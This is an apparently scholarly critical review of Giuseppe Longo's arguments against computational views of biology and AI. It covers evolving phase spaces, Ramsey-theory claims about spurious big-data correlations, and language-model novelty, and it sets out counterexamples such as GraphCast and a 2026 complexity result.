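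A physicist fixes a phase space by choosing the quantities that matter, such as position and momentum for a planet or pressure, volume and temperature for a gas. Longo and colleagues argue that evolution keeps changing which quantities matter. Their example is the heart, which exists because it helped whole organisms survive. A heart also makes noise and adds weight, but pumping blood is its function because the rest of the animal depends on it. Before any animal had a circulatory system, the volume of blood pumped per minute did not describe anything. Longo and colleagues accept that physics may fully explain how a heart works once hearts exist, but they deny that any law implied that hearts would appear.

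Selection acts on the whole organism, so we learn only afterwards which feature of a part mattered. A side effect in one environment may be vital in another. The environment changes too, because each new species is a possible food, host or shelter for others. Longo and colleagues say that a new niche "enables" what comes to live in it but does not cause it, since the decisive mutation may be a random quantum event. They argue that the possible uses of a part have no definite number or order, so no algorithm can list them. They conclude that nobody can write equations of motion for evolution, because those equations would need a list of variables.

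The paper supports this with a calculation about proteins. Twenty kinds of amino acid can form about 10²⁶⁰ different chains of 200 links, and the universe could not make them all in 10³⁹ times its present age. Most complicated things will therefore never exist, and history determines which ones do. That is a good reason for biologists to study history, but it does not show that the phase space changes. A cooling glass, as the authors point out, also visits only a few of its possible states, yet physicists describe all of them in one fixed space. A short program could also list all the proteins, given enough time. The argument for a changing phase space therefore has to rest on functions.

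Even there, a program that prints every string of letters, shortest first, will eventually list every use that anyone could describe in words. It will not pick out the uses that some future animal will depend on. The claim about evolution is more convincing as a claim about picking out those uses, but then the fact that nobody can write the list in advance doesn't settle whether it is true.

A programmer can also answer that a simulation needs no list of functions. Hurricanes form in weather models that contain only equations for air, heat and moisture. In a simulation of evolution in the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a computer's memory with self-copying programs 80 instructions long and let random errors alter them. Ray had not specified any parasites, but programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code.

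Longo could reply that every state of Ray's computer belonged to a space fixed in advance, and that "parasite" is a word an observer applied to some of those states. But the same may be true of molecules and hearts. If a machine could follow all the molecules of an early ocean, it would follow any hearts that formed there, whether or not it had a variable for pumping. Longo and colleagues answer that molecules are the wrong level, because selection acts on whole organisms, and that quantum chance enters through mutation. Chance rules out predicting the actual history of life, but a program that draws random numbers could still simulate a possible history. To exclude that, Longo has to deny that a machine can follow the molecules, and for this he needs his earlier argument about measurement and continuous processes. The 2012 argument works better against the hope of a law of evolution, written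 in biological terms, from which one could derive future species.

Evidence from artificial worlds gives Longo some support. Researchers who study open-ended evolution have often found that these worlds produce novelties early on and then level off, while the Earth's biosphere has kept producing them. This may be because a fixed set of rules can generate only so much novelty, or because the simulated worlds are so much smaller and shorter-lived than the biosphere. The evidence can't yet separate these two explanations.

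### Biologists and the argument about agency

Soto and Sonnenschein reached a similar view through laboratory work. They hold that cells, like bacteria, divide and move unless something restrains them, so a biologist should look for what restrains a cell, not for an instruction to divide. They think cancer begins when a tissue stops restraining its cells, whereas on the standard account it begins when mutations make a cell multiply. They had published the core of this theory by 1999, before they worked with Longo, so it doesn't depend on his mathematics. The cell biologist David Vaux defended the mutation theory against them in 2011, and drugs that block the product of a single mutated gene, as imatinib does in one form of leukaemia, are hard to reconcile with a purely tissue-level account. But this dispute is about cancer, and a biologist can believe that mutations cause tumours without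 believing that a cell runs a program.

In 2022, Kauffman, Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger applied the argument about unlistable functions to artificial intelligence. They argued that organisms find new uses for the things around them and that no algorithm can do this in general, which would limit general AI. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend the claim to all living things in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world" where someone has already defined the problems, while a bacterium lives in a "large world" of ambiguous signals and must first work out which of them matter. On their account, the signals matter only because the bacterium can die. They accept that a computer can simulate parts of this process but deny that the process is itself a computation, much as Longo denies that an imitation is a model.

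Longo was one of the two reviewers of the 2024 article, so it is not an independent test of his ideas. Jaeger and colleagues argue in it that an organism's way of finding what is relevant cannot be algorithmic, because it is impredicative and because organism and environment shape each other. But Longo and his co-authors had shown fifteen years earlier, with System F, that impredicativity does not rule out computation. The second reason is the argument of the 2012 paper applied to a single lifetime, and the reply about lower-level rules applies to it as well.

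## Data-driven AI and Longo's place among continental critics

A data-driven program looks for regularities in records, whereas the programs that solve a pendulum's equations or imitate an embryo start from a theory. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, claimed that with enough data, scientists could do without theories because correlation would be enough. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) set out to prove him wrong mathematically. They object only to the idea that regularities in data can replace explanation, not to data analysis itself. Early astronomers, for example, learned to predict eclipses, and Chinese doctors to inoculate against smallpox, from regularities that nobody could yet explain.

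Calude and Longo begin with how long a forecaster must wait for a past state to recur. Henri Poincaré proved that many deterministic systems eventually come back close to almost any earlier state, and Mark Kac later showed that the average wait is the inverse of that state's probability. Suppose 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and each second one ball, chosen at random, switches urns. All the balls will be back in the first urn after about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, or some three trillion times the age of the universe. Because the wait grows exponentially with the number of variables, Calude and Longo conclude that nobody can predict reliably by analogy with the past. They quote a group of physicists who give weather forecasting as an example.

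Weather forecasting has since become a counterexample. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a neural network trained on about forty years of past weather, which forecast the next ten days more accurately than the leading physics-based system on most measures. GraphCast learns how local patterns of wind and pressure change over six hours. Those patterns recur constantly, so it does not need a whole day's weather to recur. Physics still contributed, since a physics-based model had reconstructed the past weather from scattered observations. The argument about recurrence applies to matching whole states of the world, but learning from data seldom requires that.

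### Patterns that size guarantees

The paper centres on a theorem that the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927. The numbers from 1 to 8 can each be coloured red or blue without any three equally spaced numbers sharing a colour, for example by making 1, 4, 5 and 8 red and the rest blue. With 9 numbers this is impossible. If 4 and 6 were both red, then 2, 5 and 8 would have to be blue, since each is equally spaced with 4 and 6. But 2, 5 and 8 are also equally spaced, so 4 and 6 must differ. Let 4 be red and 6 blue, and let 5 be red (a blue 5 leads to the same argument in mirror image). The other colours then follow one by one, until three equally spaced numbers share a colour.

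| Number | Must be | To avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | blue | red 3, 4, 5 |
| 9 | red | blue 3, 6, 9 |
| 7 | blue | red 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | blue | red 1, 5, 9 |
| 8 | red | blue 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | blue | red 2, 5, 8 |

Now 1, 2 and 3 are all blue, and the attempt fails.

The general theorem covers any number of colours and any number of repeats. An analyst might mark each month red if cheese sales rose and blue if they fell. Once the row of months is long enough, one colour must recur at a regular interval as many times as the analyst likes, as it would if the colours had been assigned by coin toss. Someone without a theory could take this pattern for a law.

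Calude and Longo also use Ramsey's theorem, which deals with relations instead of order. Among any six guests at a party, either three all know one another or three are all strangers. To see why, pick any guest, who must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. Suppose the guest knows three. If two of them know each other, they and the first guest are three mutual acquaintances. If no two do, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning, with "knows" and "is a stranger to" swapped, covers the other case. Larger sets guarantee larger groups of this kind.

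### Are most correlations spurious?

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. This definition is too broad if taken literally, because a random generator could by chance produce any finite record, including one that links smoking to lung cancer. They need a narrower definition, in which a correlation is spurious if a random database of the same size would also contain it.

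Calude and Longo argue that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious. They define randomness in terms of compression, calling a string of digits random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten binary digits shorter than itself. Nearly all long strings are therefore close to random, yet each contains the patterns that the two theorems guarantee.

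This step counts every possible string once, which treats the databases people collect as a fair sample of all possible databases. The paper's own example suggests they are not. Calude and Longo report that a good compression program shortens files by 13.6 per cent on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 binary digits has less than one chance in 10⁸² of shrinking that much. If ordinary files regularly shrink that much, they are not random strings. The argument therefore establishes the proportion of correlations that would be spurious across all conceivable databases, but not the proportion in any actual one. This objection has no published source.

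The size of real databases raises another difficulty. In *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), Longo conceded that the size needed to guarantee a pattern is "truly 'huge'", but replied that big-data enthusiasts always say larger is better. For two colours, mathematicians know the exact size only up to six repeats, and a 1968 result by Elwyn Berlekamp gives minimum values for longer patterns.

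| Equally spaced repeats | Length of row that guarantees them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 35 |
| 5 | 178 |
| 6 | 1,132 |
| 30 | more than 15 billion |
| 100 | more than 10³¹ |

*Digital forensics and the big data deluge* (Olivier, 2020) applies the theorem to criminal evidence. Olivier warns that a defence lawyer can always ask how an examiner knows that a pattern means anything. The paper's example is a computer process that moves between five states, with a hundred regular repeats. The theorem requires at least as long a row for five states, or "colours", as for two, so it would guarantee this pattern only in a log of more than 10³¹ entries. Olivier assumes that investigators will have enough data, overlooking the fact that no computer keeps such a log. All the data that humanity creates in a year come to roughly 10²⁴ binary digits.

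Chance, however, produces patterns in data sets much too small for the theorem to guarantee them. A million coin tosses will almost certainly include thirty equally spaced tosses with the same result. The tosses contain about 17 billion equally spaced series of thirty, and each has about a one in 500 million chance of being all heads or all tails. The worry about meaningless patterns is therefore sound, but ordinary probability is enough to justify it without Ramsey theory. Statisticians can also estimate how many patterns chance should produce and discount them.

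Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, tried to discount the guaranteed patterns too. Pawliuk (2018), in *Ramsey Theory and Big Data*, describes the project as following Calude and Longo's lead. Pawliuk and Waddell compared 435 members of the US Congress on sixteen votes from 1984 and called two members similar if they differed on at most a chosen number of votes. A 1959 formula guarantees that in about a quarter of all trios, the three pairs will be all similar or all dissimilar. With a limit of nine votes, 27.1 per cent of trios were uniform, barely above the guaranteed 24.8 per cent, while with a limit of five, 59 per cent were.

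Pawliuk and Waddell call such an excess "potentially meaningful". Part of it is trivial, since a limit so strict that hardly any two members count as similar will make nearly every trio uniform. But the guaranteed share stays near a quarter however large the database becomes, so for this kind of pattern, adding data does not obscure any excess beyond that share.

### Testing a pattern on new data

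In 2020 the economist Gary Smith supported Calude and Longo with simulations. He generated an outcome from five variables plus noise, hid those five among variables made of random numbers, and used a standard procedure to choose the variables that seemed to predict the outcome. With 100 observations and 100 candidate variables, about 60 per cent of the chosen variables were random. With 50 observations and 1,000 candidates, the predictions matched the original data perfectly but had an average correlation of only 0.097 with new data.

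Smith presents these results as illustrations of Calude and Longo's argument, though the simulations do not use their theorems. The simulations show what happens when a program has many variables to choose from and few observations. When Smith added observations, the program chose fewer random variables. This matters for Calude and Longo's remark that too much information tends to behave like very little, because extra variables made the program's selections worse while extra observations improved them.

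The difference between old and new data also limits what the theorem shows, although this objection too has no published source. If each number from 1 to 9 is given one of two colours, Van der Waerden's theorem guarantees that three evenly spaced numbers will share a colour. If those numbers are 1, 5 and 9, nothing follows about the colour of 13. If the colours come from coin tosses, a pattern that exists only because of the size of the data has no more than an even chance of continuing at each new step. Calude and Longo argue that no algorithm can distinguish such patterns from the others. This may be true of a fixed database, but an analyst can also collect new data and see whether a pattern continues.

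Smith replies to a version of this point. If a program tests a million random variables at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50,000 will pass on one half of the data, and about 2,500 of those will pass again on the other half. After such a large search, one successful check proves little. But each further independent test removes about 95 per cent of the variables that remain, so three more would probably leave none. The problem persists where new data are scarce, as in economic history.

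Language models provide a large-scale check. If most of the regularities they learn appeared only because the dataset was large, training them on more text should make them worse at predicting unfamiliar text. Researchers have repeatedly found that it makes them better.

Data-driven AI does make serious mistakes, but often for reasons unrelated to the size of the database. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could recognise which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. A network that uses this clue will do well in tests on new images from the same hospitals but worse elsewhere. Longo's plea for theory fits this case well, because one has to know how the images were collected to understand why the network fails.

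### Language models and novelty

In the essay on language models, Longo repeats the point about big data but relies mainly on a distinction between emergence and novelty. Nobody calls a hurricane creative, although it emerges in a shape that can't be predicted exactly. Longo thinks a language model's sentences emerge in a similar way from the probabilities of word sequences in human writing, with some randomness that the makers add to give an illusion of creativity. Novelty, for him, is a new way of making sense of a situation, by someone with a body and a history who takes a risk. His examples are a jazz singer who varies a few notes of a standard before an audience, and the decision to describe the planets from the Sun's point of view, which no amount of data implied.

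Longo adds that methods which search for the most probable sequence tend towards the average, a kind of mechanised common sense. This describes only part of how current models work. A trained model calculates each word from billions of numbers adjusted in training, rather than looking up paths through a store of sentences. Developers often train it further by rewarding correct solutions to problems, which need not resemble average human writing. Longo also reports a claim that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction because these need longer chains of connections than the models can handle, but models now write such proofs routinely.

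A mathematical result from October 2026 is a harder test of his criterion. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers contains three that add up to zero, such as −7, 2 and 5. One method is to sort the list and then, for each number, move two markers inwards from the ends to look for a pair that brings the total to zero. For n numbers this takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points.

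According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), most specialists believed that neither exponent could be lowered, largely because many people had tried and failed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the change from 2 to 1.9992 would save about one per cent of the steps, so the result matters for theory but has almost no practical importance. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

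Longo's essay predates the result, so any view of it attributed to him is an inference. He could well call it emergence, on the reading that the model connected closely related pieces of human work. The proof modifies known constructions by Don Coppersmith and Arnold Schönhage, and Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, had already tried the same approach on other constructions without success. People had also posed the two problems and decided that they mattered.

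But Longo also holds that every new proof in mathematics needs new concepts and structures. Either this proof contains a new concept, which a machine produced, or new proofs can do without them. The result is equally hard to reconcile with the idea of mechanised common sense, since most specialists thought no such algorithms existed. Longo can still reserve novelty for beings with bodies and histories, for whom something is at stake. But his criterion then concerns where a work comes from, and no theorem that a machine proves, however surprising, could count against it.

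### Media theorists and philosophers

Longo explains the argument about data to a wider public in the interview with Bartolini in *Glass Bead*, a journal of art, science and philosophy. He connects it with what the jurist Alain Supiot calls governance by numbers, in which managers replace judgement with scores. One example is the ranking of researchers by how often others cite them within two or five years. Bartolini invites Longo to develop his views and does not challenge them.

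In the interview, Longo leaves out an important qualification of the theorem. He says that any given correlation will hold in every large enough set of numbers, but the theorem guarantees only that some colour will recur regularly, not that a particular colour will. If every month in a row is blue, for example, there is no red pattern, however long the row is. Longo also cites Uber's driverless taxis as a failed promise and suggests that automated cars may need electronic tracks. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in several American cities in driverless cars without such tracks.

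*The Organism Is a Theory* (Longo and Nocek 2025) combines essays by Longo and his collaborators with a conversation held over four days in June 2022. Adam Nocek, a philosopher of technology at Arizona State University, writes in the preface to the conversation that vigorous objection is a way of respecting a scientist's work, but the preface itself is admiring. Nocek values how Longo moves between mathematics, biology and Renaissance painting. He treats Turing's papers of 1950 and 1952 as a refrain that holds the discussion together, but does not ask whether Longo reads them correctly.

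Longo wrote a long review of a book on the philosophy of contemporary mathematics by the Colombian mathematician Fernando Zalamea. In *Answer to Giuseppe Longo*, Zalamea (2015) thanks him and offers no rebuttal. He welcomes Longo's view that mathematics grows out of human action in the world, and criticizes analytic philosophers for neglecting it. He also takes up Longo's remark that a measurement is always an interval, and infers that the natural logic of a continuous world must be topological, dealing with regions and nearness instead of exact points. De Freitas, in *Mathematics in the middle*, also draws on both mathematicians to discuss measurement and matter. Computation is marginal to the exchange between Longo and Zalamea, and neither text examines Longo's case against computationalism.

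Mark Hansen, a media theorist at Duke University, relies more on Longo's mathematics in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself* (2024). He disagrees with the philosopher Beatrice Fazi about where the unpredictability of computing comes from. Fazi starts from results such as Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. She infers that computation has its own, purely formal indeterminacy. Hansen answers that no computation exists apart from the physical events that carry it out. He draws on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead as well as on Longo's letter to Turing and his 2023 book.

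Hansen takes from Longo the idea that fluctuations too small to measure escape the digital record and may later grow into visible effects. He calls what escapes the "incomputable" and says that Longo's account conclusively demonstrates its presence in every act of computation, but he does not check the mathematics. Fazi uses "incomputable" for something that no program can calculate, whereas Hansen uses it for whatever a measurement leaves out, so the two accounts could both be true.

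Longo's own description of digital machines also counts against Hansen's use of it. Engineers design chips to treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small fluctuations disappear at each step instead of growing. This is why the computer in Longo's restart argument can repeat itself exactly. If unmeasured fluctuations shaped every step of a computation, as Hansen supposes, the computer's second run would diverge from its first.
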